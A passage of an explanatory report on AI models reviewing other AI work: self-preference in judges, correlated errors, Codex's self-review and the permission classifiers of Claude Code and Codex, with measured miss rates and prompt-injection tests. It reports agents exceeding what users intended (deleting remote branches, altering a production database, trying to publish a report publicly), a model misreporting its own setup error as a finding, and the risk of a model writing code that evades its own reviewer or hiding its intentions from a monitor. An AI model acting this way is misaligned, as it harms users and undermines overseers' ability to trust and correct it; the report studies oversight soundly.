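In many pipelines, a model has to choose between pieces of work, such as its own draft and a colleague's. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On such tasks, a model that chose its own draft over an employee's would probably be choosing the worse one.

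A model could make such a choice without favouritism, because it may fail to see what makes the human work better. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of tests in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the limit on the length of other models' output too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, although its own setup had caused them. A fresh reviewer that saw only the write-up might well accept the finding, and would need to inspect the settings to catch the mistake.

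*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tried to separate missing knowledge from favouritism. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is right will sometimes choose its own wrong answer, and a simple count would include that choice as self-preference. The paper therefore compared the results with a baseline from stand-in models of similar ability. On MATH500, a set of competition math problems, this reduced the measured self-preference of 11 models by 98.8% on average. For Qwen2.5-72B, it fell from 54.1% to 20.0%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, seven of the 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers. So missing knowledge accounts for most of the apparent bias on the math problems, but not on the exam questions.

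A familiar style could account for some of what remains. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work that attributed self-preference to models giving higher scores to text they can easily predict, which includes their own. If this explanation is right, models should also prefer text from closely related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found such a preference in 9 of the 12 pairings among models built on Qwen. A team whose reviewer is a smaller or newer model from the same family as its agent may therefore get a less independent review than it expects.

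But many models don't favour their own output. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) measured self-preference in 20 models on a scale where zero means no bias. Eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down, and three were close to zero. The scores ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that marks down its own work should miss fewer of its own mistakes but raise more false alarms, so a team needs to measure which way its chosen model is biased.

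### Fresh context or different model

The explanations lead to different expectations about what will help.

| Reason for missing the error | Fresh context, same model | Different model |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Little help, unless the reviewer also gets new information | Helps if the other model knows more |
| Commitment to earlier work | Should remove most of the effect | Should also help |
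| Familiar style | Little help, because the text is the same | Should help, but less if the models are closely related |

A September 2026 experiment compared self-review with review by a model from another family. One model answered questions, a reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, and the first model revised the rejected ones. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found that self-review detected a larger share of the errors than any other arrangement, which is evidence against a general tendency of models to overlook their own mistakes. But self-review also rejected 35% of the correct answers and did not significantly improve accuracy. The reviewer from the other family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy.

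Self-review produced one useful repair for every 6.6 rejections, compared with one for every 2.3 from the other family's reviewer. Self-review also rejected 18 correct answers. The first model repeated 15 of them unchanged and made the other three wrong. Self-review did little damage mainly because the model kept most of these correct answers. If it had changed all 18, its accuracy would have ended up lower than with no review.

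The paper attributes this result to the reviewer's capability. Like Song's test with GPT-5.4, it leaves open how much of the benefit comes from using a different model and how much from using a better one. The distinction matters when the strongest model available is also the one doing the work, because a company then has to choose between a more capable reviewer and a more independent one.

### Why correlated errors matter

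Independence matters because a second reviewer is useful only for what the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of bad changes. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. If reviewers with the same miss rate m have misses that correlate at ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

With a correlation of 0.5, the rate is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%, three times the 4% expected under independence.

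| Correlation between misses | Both reviewers miss | Second reviewer's miss rate on what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 80% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

Out of 100 bad changes, the first reviewer lets 20 through. If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second lets 12 of those 20 through, although it would catch 80 of the 100 by itself. An independent second reviewer that missed 60% of bad changes would also let 12 of the 20 through. A weaker reviewer with different weaknesses can therefore be more useful than a second copy of a strong one, provided that it doesn't raise too many false alarms.

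Models agree in their errors often enough for this to matter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On a four-option question, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. In results from HELM, a collection of benchmarks, two related Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of theirs, although no public information links the two models. They were both wrong on about 22% of all the questions. That pair is an extreme case, but across the datasets more accurate models tended to agree more in their errors, so better models may make less independent reviewers.

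The correlation in the formula concerns whether two reviewers fail on the same items, not whether they give the same wrong answer. Shared wrong answers are still a problem for review, because a reviewer that reaches the same wrong answer has nothing to object to. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* gives a better idea of the correlation. If every pair of judges were equally correlated, nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones would imply a correlation of about 0.39. At that level, two reviewers that each miss 20% of bad changes would both miss the same change about 10% of the time.

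A model can catch some of its mistakes while it is writing, so the ones that reach review are those it has already missed at least once. A copy of the same model may find these harder to catch than an average error. Tests with planted errors could therefore underestimate the reviewer's miss rate, even if the reviewer works in a fresh context. A more realistic test would use mistakes that the working model made and left in, and would count how many each candidate reviewer misses, alone and together with the others.

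## OpenAI's code reviewer, built on the model that writes the code

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes and reviews code changes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the same underlying model does both tasks. A Codex review of a Codex change is therefore self-review. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found that Codex had reviewed about 54% of the public Codex-written pull requests that had an AI review. The reviewer comments on finished changes and is separate from the feature that approves Codex's actions while it works.

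### What the reviewer can see

Earlier tools mostly gave a model the diff (the lines that a change adds and removes) and perhaps some surrounding code. This is fast, but a change can look correct in those lines and still break something in another file. The payment fix, for example, might block repeat requests in a way that also stops refunds. The Codex reviewer can open any file in the repository and run the code.

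OpenAI hired experienced engineers to grade review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5 found many important problems when given only the diff, but it also raised many false alarms. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had the whole repository and could run code, and separate training for code review improved it further. The comments were hard to grade. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describes dismissing comments as wrong and discovering after an hour of investigation that Codex was right.

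OpenAI calls the reviewer a support tool, not a replacement for careful judgment. In the same week, Nicholson's *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (2025) described a way of working that keeps people "fully accountable for every line that ships". Less than a year later, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) listed OpenAI among the companies where agents develop software with little or no human involvement. That raises the question of whether such a reviewer could review code alone.

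### Why finding a fault can cost less than writing the change

An agent that fixes the double charges has to find the cause, choose a solution and edit every affected file, and it may try several approaches. A reviewer can reject the result with one counterexample, such as a customer who means to buy the same thing twice. Trębacz and colleagues expect checking to need less computation than writing because a few well-chosen guesses can be enough to show that a change is wrong.

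This advantage applies to rejecting a change, where one counterexample is enough. To approve a change, a reviewer has to rule out every serious fault. Human sign-off includes approval, so easy fault-finding covers only part of what the model would take over.

OpenAI tested the new reviewer on problems that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed. It measured recall, the share of these problems that the reviewer found, while varying how much computation the reviewer could use. Even with a small fraction of the computation that had gone into writing the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. More computation mostly reduced false alarms. However, recall was consistently lower on code written by Codex than on code written by people, and it fell faster as the budget shrank. Blind spots shared by Codex and the reviewer could explain this, but so could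 differences between the two sets of code.

Recall on known bugs doesn't measure how many other bugs the reviewer misses. Suppose code contains 100 serious bugs, and the earlier model found 50. If the new reviewer finds 45 of those 50, its measured recall is 90%. It may have found all of the other 50 or none, so its true recall could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. The known bugs are also probably easier for another model to find, since a model has already found them.

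### How authors respond to its comments

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. These last two figures are an imperfect measure of whether the comments are correct, because an author might change code to satisfy a wrong comment or ignore a correct one about a trivial problem.

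OpenAI also uses these figures to watch for signs that Codex might be learning to write code that gets past its own checks, a danger specific to self-review. It has no direct measure of this, and takes the similar response to both kinds of code as a sign that the reviewer still works. But the figures could easily miss the problem. If Codex began to write bugs that its reviewer could not recognise, the reviewer would not comment on them, and the 46% could stay the same because it is a share of the comments made. The 36% might fall, but it would also fall if Codex's code got better.

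Outside data on the comments are broadly similar. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) found that developers on popular Python projects had marked 54.8% of Codex's 2,267 comments as resolved, compared with 72.9% for Copilot and 67.2% for Cursor, another coding tool. Functional defects were the subject of 88.6% of Codex's resolved comments and 18.1% of Copilot's, so Codex seems to be the narrower reviewer. Developers can mark a comment as resolved without changing the code, and a comment left open isn't necessarily wrong. Among 470 unresolved comments with replies, drawn from all three tools, developers had accepted 114 and rejected 67 as incorrect.

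### When a comment is worth raising

A reviewer with too many false alarms soon loses its readers, so OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for higher precision, the share of comments that are right. It wants comments that maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

C_saved is the cost that a correct comment avoids, C_human verification is the cost of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the further damage if it is wrong. If p is the chance that the comment is right, it is worth raising when

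p > (C_human verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm).

Suppose a comment takes 10 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 20. If catching the bug would save two hours later, the comment is worth raising when it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If catching it would save 30 minutes, the chance must be above 60%. A comment about a typo that saves five minutes is never worth raising, even if it is certain to be right.

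These costs apply when a person reads the comments and might catch what the reviewer leaves out. Without that person, an unreported bug is more likely to reach customers, so C_saved rises. If another agent checks the comments, the cost of verification also falls. Both changes lower the threshold for raising a comment, so a reviewer tuned for human readers will hold back comments that it should raise when it replaces human review. OpenAI already treats the two jobs differently. In the automated checks it uses while training Codex to write code, it prioritizes catching mistakes over avoiding false alarms.

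### What a review with no comments proves

The table compares two settings of an imaginary reviewer on 1,000 changes, 100 of which contain a serious bug.

| | Tuned to avoid false alarms | Tuned to catch more bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Bad changes flagged | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Good changes flagged | 27 of 900 | 270 of 900 |
| Share of flagged changes that are bad | 69% | 25% |
| Changes with no comment | 913 | 640 |
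| Bad changes among those | 40 (4.4%) | 10 (1.6%) |

Most developers would prefer to work with the first setting. But if the company merged every change that drew no comment, it would let through four times as many bad changes with the first setting as with the second.

AI reviewers do leave out bugs that they can find. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) traced 1,000 bugs in open-source projects back to the pull requests that introduced them. People had caught half of the bugs during review and the other half only after the merge. The researchers gave agents the original changes, with no hint that they contained bugs, and counted a bug as found if it appeared in an agent's top five comments. With a standard prompt that favours important findings, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 65.6% of the bugs that people had caught in review and 49.0% of those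 they had missed. A prompt that asked for more comprehensive findings raised these figures to 71.3% and 54.0%, at slightly lower cost. The benchmark doesn't count false alarms, so we don't know how much time readers would spend on them.

The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% and 64.2%. The agents did worse on two large private repositories, where bugs more often depended on knowledge of the project. Across six leading models, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was supposed to do. This matters for self-review because an agent usually writes the description as well as the code, so its misunderstanding can reach the reviewer even in a fresh context.

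A model can also state that faulty code is correct. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a small test with planted bugs in which Claude found textbook errors every time, but its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% for bugs that required specialist knowledge. For one function that used the wrong interpolation method, all five AI reviews objected to something else and declared the implementation correct. Yang and colleagues conclude that current agents can replace human review only for narrow changes with minor consequences.

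### People reviewing with a model's help

OpenAI's earlier reviewer, CriticGPT, gave encouraging results when people worked with it. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, and OpenAI used ratings of bug reports to train a version of GPT-4 as a critic. The critic caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Contractors who started from the critic's report were more thorough than contractors alone, but no more thorough than the critic. They included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic did alone. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they mainly filtered its output. The code was also short, and the critic did not have to navigate between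 files as the Codex reviewer does.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found no such benefit. In the study, 29 developers reviewed small programs with planted problems, either from scratch or starting from a GPT-4 review. The GPT-4 reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from them ended with a median of 50%, the same as developers working alone. Adding GPT-4's findings to an equally good search of their own should have brought them to about 70%, but they concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had flagged. They also saved no time, because they had to read and check its comments.

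The two results are compatible if people add little to a report once they have seen it. CriticGPT was better than the contractors at finding bugs, so its report raised their results, while GPT-4 was no better than the developers. In a third condition, Tufano and colleagues gave developers a list of every planted problem, presented as an AI review, and the developers usually reported every problem on it. How well people do with a model's report seems to depend mostly on how good the report is, although Tufano's experiment had only 24 reviews in each condition.

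This makes the most favourable figure for teamwork look optimistic. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Claude Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in their benchmark, compared with 71.9% for Opus alone and 50% for people alone. People score 50% because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and missed. The combined figure counts every bug that people had caught, plus the 64.2% of missed bugs that Opus found. It therefore assumes that people would have searched just as hard after reading Opus's report.

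People who review changes themselves notice different things from AI reviewers. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested AI reviewers on changes to agent instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. Of 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised, Codex raised 1.3% and the best AI reviewer 3.9%. Comments about something missing made up 24.6% of human comments and 5.4% of AI comments. The scoring gave no credit for valid problems that people had overlooked, so the results are stronger evidence of how much the reviews differ than of which is better. Tests can't check most of what these files contain, so the files may be especially hard for a model to review.

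Human review can decline as AI review spreads. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer's approvals without comment about doubled. Each reviewer also had about twice as many pull requests to handle, so the change may reflect workload as well as trust in the AI reviews. The share of reverts fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but many defects never lead to a revert.

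Research on automation distinguishes following bad advice from missing a problem that the tool did not flag, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls an error of omission. A clean report can lead to errors of omission. At OpenAI, Trębacz already sees people relying on the reviewer for verification, and warns that they could take its thumbs-up to mean that code is safe to deploy. Tufano and colleagues recommend that people finish their own review before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence from other kinds of decisions that committing to an answer first reduces over-reliance. Reviewing in this order keeps people's search for problems independent of the model's, but it saves no reviewing time, so a company with more code than its people can read still has to decide which changes they should review.

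## Models that answer permission prompts in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review send risky actions to a model for approval instead of to the user. OpenAI's code reviewer comments on finished changes, but these models review actions before the agent takes them, and some of those actions are hard to undo. Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its agents went further than employees intended. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote code repository. In another, an agent tried to alter a production database. Anthropic has also measured how well people review risky actions.

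### Which actions skip review in auto mode

Suppose the agent fixing the double charges works in auto mode. It can read and edit the payment code without approval, because reading changes nothing and the user can undo edits to project files through version control. It can then run the project's tests too, if the user has written a rule that allows that command. To reproduce the bug, the agent next tries to empty a shared test database. No rule covers that, so the action goes to the classifier.

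Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let almost anything through, such as one that allows every Python command. Many users write such rules to avoid prompts, and leaving them in force would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Narrower rules still apply, although Anthropic warns that even these can allow a destructive option the user did not foresee. To guard against this, users can send nearly every shell command to the classifier, which adds a short wait each time.

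According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, edits to some sensitive files, such as the agent's own settings, go to the classifier even when a rule allows them. If Claude Code recognises a command that would delete the user's home directory or the whole project folder, it prompts the user in the terminal and blocks the command if nobody answers within two minutes.

The default rules have changed since March 2026. At launch, they blocked pushes straight to the main branch because these skip review. They now allow a push to any ordinary branch of the current repository, including main, as long as its content breaks no other rule. They block the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved. In a project that doesn't protect its main branch, an agent in auto mode can therefore add code there without human sign-off. A team can require a prompt before each push, but that rule applies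 only when the command is written in the usual way.

### A fast check and a slower one

The classifier first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under instructions to err towards blocking. Any action it lets through runs at once. If it flags the action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides. This takes less compute than reasoning about every action, and it removes most of the false alarms. But the second check can overturn a correct block. It also can't catch anything the first check missed, because it looks only at flagged actions.

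Anthropic published these results on 25 March 2026:

| Test set | Measure | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' work | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 safe actions, the first check alone would block 850, and the two checks together would block 40. If the agent also attempted 10 dangerous actions, adding the second check would let through about one more of them. The second check is therefore worth adding for routine work, but not where a single missed action could destroy a customer database.

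The 17% is about nine misses in 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused at the time or a later check flagged, so it leaves out any dangerous action that went unnoticed. For the same reason, it can't show whether the classifier is better or worse than a person.

The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, because the agent's prose and the tool results could mislead it. When Anthropic added the prose and the tool results, the classifier did worse on the real cases, perhaps because a longer record gives the agent's own account more influence. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it had the lowest miss rate but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The agent still reads the tool results, so a separate scan checks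 them for planted instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

The classifier now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. If that model is unavailable, Claude Code usually falls back on the model doing the work, which then reviews itself.

### When a person gets control back

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. If the user approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes. When the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

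Claude Code used to end an unattended run that reached the limit on blocked actions, because nobody was there to take over. According to Anthropic, it now denies the action and lets the agent keep working. Unattended runs start in manual mode unless the team chooses otherwise, so Claude Code denies any action that needs approval and wasn't approved in advance.

When one agent gives work to another, the first agent's instructions look like a user's to the second agent, so a task that no person requested would appear to be authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and reviews the second agent's work before the first agent reads the report on it. If the classifier finds a problem in the work, it adds a warning to the report but doesn't withhold it.

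Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to push anything until they have looked at it. The classifier enforces the limit until the user lifts it, even if the agent judges that the condition has been met. But the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation at each check, so the limit can be lost if Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space and drops the message that set it. Anthropic therefore recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen.

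### Codex reviews only what leaves the sandbox

Codex relies first on a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses that the agent's commands can reach. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex enforces these limits on the user's machine. The agent can work within the limits without approval. Auto-review acts only when the agent asks to go beyond them, for example to download something or edit a file elsewhere on the computer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the feature changes who reviews these requests but gives the agent no new permissions.

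Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the process with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

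In manual mode, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. The example doesn't include a count of how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous. Assuming all seven refusals were correct, Auto-review probably let through about one dangerous action if it catches 90% of them, or about seven if it catches only half in real use.

OpenAI's recall figures for Auto-review come from artificial or modified cases because real traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. On prompt injections, it refused 99.3% in three categories of attack, but 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious. On a third benchmark, recall was 96.1%, but a sequence of actions counted as caught if Auto-review refused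 any one of them.

The miss rates of 9.7% for Auto-review and 17% for auto mode do not show that Auto-review misses fewer dangerous actions. Anthropic's figure comes from actions that agents attempted in real sessions, and artificial cases may be easier to recognise. The two companies also tested different cases, and each decided for itself which actions counted as dangerous.

The reviewers also work from different evidence. Auto-review is a Codex agent that can see tool results and the messages the main agent shows the user, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything, so it could check whether a database is really a test copy. Anthropic's classifier can't look anything up, but text planted in a web page can't reach it directly.

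Inside its sandbox, Codex could delete uncommitted work in its own workspace without Auto-review seeing the command. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier is instructed by default to block such commands. But if a user runs auto mode without Claude Code's optional sandbox, a command that the classifier wrongly approves can reach anything the user's account can.

After a refusal, Codex tells the agent to find a materially safer way or ask the user, and it forbids workarounds. It stops the current turn after three refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a refused action, but Auto-review treats that approval only as further evidence and may refuse again, so the user can't always override a refusal in this mode.

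Cursor's version falls between the two. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a small classifier that can open files before it decides, because the safety of a command that runs a script depends on what the script contains. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, compared with about 1% for OpenAI's reviewer. These rates depend heavily on which actions reach each reviewer, so they can't show which one is stricter. Gomes and McPeak do not report a miss rate.

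### How often people catch a dangerous command

How well a classifier that misses 10–20% of dangerous actions can replace a person depends on how many of them people miss. The best evidence on that comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

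The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, which is enough to work out how many both caught and how many neither did.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

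If the classifier and the person both had to approve each command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. This small gain would have required bringing back every prompt. People refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5.2%), compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

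A human reviewer could still add a lot. One who caught 80% of the 116 would have raised detection to about 98%. The testers were answering prompts throughout their sessions, and someone who saw only a few difficult cases might look harder at each one, but the study didn't test this.

### How far the result applies to real work

The testers were not working on their own projects. A developer who owns the database has more to lose and is more likely to notice that a command points at the wrong one. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Owners would have to catch dangerous commands six and a half times as often as the testers did to match the classifier. The classifier is therefore probably better than people who answer prompts in the usual way, at least on obvious dangers, but how much better is much less certain.

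The planted commands also suited the classifier, because nothing in the testers' work called for them and recognising the danger was enough to get the answer right. In real use, an agent may take a dangerous action because the user asked for something close to it, and most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March were of this kind. The study compares how well people and the model find errors, but gives little evidence about which is better at judging whether an action is authorised.

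It also reports no false alarm rate for either, even though a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false alarm rate from March suggests that auto mode isn't catching commands by blocking nearly everything, but that figure comes from different actions and an earlier version of the classifier.

Anthropic commissioned the study, published the results and used them to support a change to its own product, which is a reason to want a replication, although the vendor recorded the testers' answers and the counts are public. In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) finds it entirely believable that auto mode is safer than constant prompts, but notes that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

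### What approval fatigue explains

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as approval requests accumulate. In the August study, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with session length. Fatigue made the testers considerably worse at catching dangerous commands, but they missed about 83% even near the start. They may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts or may not have understood the commands, and shorter sessions would fix neither problem.

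Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March, and takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone is weak evidence of that, because if one prompt in 500 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.8% of prompts. OpenAI presents a similar rate as a strength of Auto-review, which approves about 99% of the requests it reviews.

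Users' efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users of Claude Code had written at least one rule to let shell commands through, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. For these users, the realistic alternative to a classifier is often no review at all. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) reports a survey of 203 coding agent users. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The respondents were working in their own way on their own tasks, so the habit isn't limited to paid testers.

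People give some requests more attention than others. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the difference is surely that a plan contains more to disagree with, including matters of taste. Nobody has planted dangerous steps in plans to measure how many of them reviewers catch. Still, the figures suggest that a team with limited human attention should prioritize reviewing plans over single commands.

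Claude Code already supports this division of work. In plan mode, the agent investigates and proposes changes without editing the code, and the user can approve the plan and switch to auto mode in one step. But the agent may then do things that weren't in the plan. At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier blocked it. A person who had approved a plan to upload the report would have had no reason to expect the agent to try publishing it.

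### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity 7 represented damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The rate was higher for manual sessions at every severity level tested.

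This evidence comes from real projects, unlike the experiment's, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. For example, manual and auto mode could each have 100,000 sessions, with serious harm in 63. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the session counts needed to rule this out.

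The people in the two groups may also have differed. Auto mode was still optional at the time, so cautious users may have chosen manual approval for their riskiest work. Some actions in manual sessions may have run without a prompt because a user's own rule allowed them, and any harm they caused would be little evidence of how well people review.

Using a model as the grader may also bias the comparison. If the grader tends to overlook the same harms as the classifier, it will mark the classifier's misses as harmless and make auto mode look safer than it is. Having people grade a random sample from each group, without telling them which mode each session used, would show how large this effect is. The comparison is modest evidence that auto mode does no worse than typical manual use.

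### Resistance to deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode's classifier with artificial attacks designed to get past it. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, where attacks are rarer and less carefully designed.

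Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, another outside company, to test prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run 10 times against each model.

| Agent | Attack success without the model's review | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% for all three models tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Auto mode's perfect score is weak evidence of how well it stops attacks, because the Claude models resisted almost all of them without it. Auto-review had many more attacks to stop and cut their success rate by about 70%, but attacks on Codex still succeeded more often than attacks on Claude with no review. Most of the difference between the products seems to come from the agents rather than their reviewers. The attacks had also been tuned against an earlier Claude model, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review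 by the time Anthropic published the results.

### What the companies advise and what they turn on

Both companies acknowledge that these tools have limits. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its documentation says that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused. They also warn that Auto-review isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

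Claude Code and Codex differ more in their defaults than in their warnings. Anthropic introduced auto mode in *Auto mode for Claude Code* as an optional research preview for Team customers. In August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. In current versions of Claude Code, it is the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan and through every cloud provider. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode, and people who had already chosen another mode generally keep it.

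Codex still asks a person for approval by default. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, recommends this setting for most tasks. In the desktop app, users have to enable Auto-review in the settings and then select it. OpenAI requires Auto-review for internal use of Codex, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026). Cursor has made its classifier the default for new users.

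Anthropic's choice of default conflicts slightly with its advice about production systems, because many users will never change the setting. The classifier partly compensates by blocking production deployments unless the user has specifically asked for one. That request authorises the deployment in advance, but nobody has to look at the exact command before it runs.

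## Independent tests with ambiguous instructions

Anthropic ran or commissioned the tests of auto mode described so far. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) was the first independent evaluation. It introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests that leave some doubt about what the agent may touch.

### How AmPermBench works

The requests cover four routine operations tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computing cluster, restarting faulty services and deleting stored files. Each task has 32 versions, which combine four levels of specificity, four of reach and two of risk. The least specific version of a cancellation request mentions only that a job "could use some attention". For cancellations, reach goes from one named job to all the stale jobs in a range of ticket numbers, and risk depends on whether the jobs are in development or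 production.

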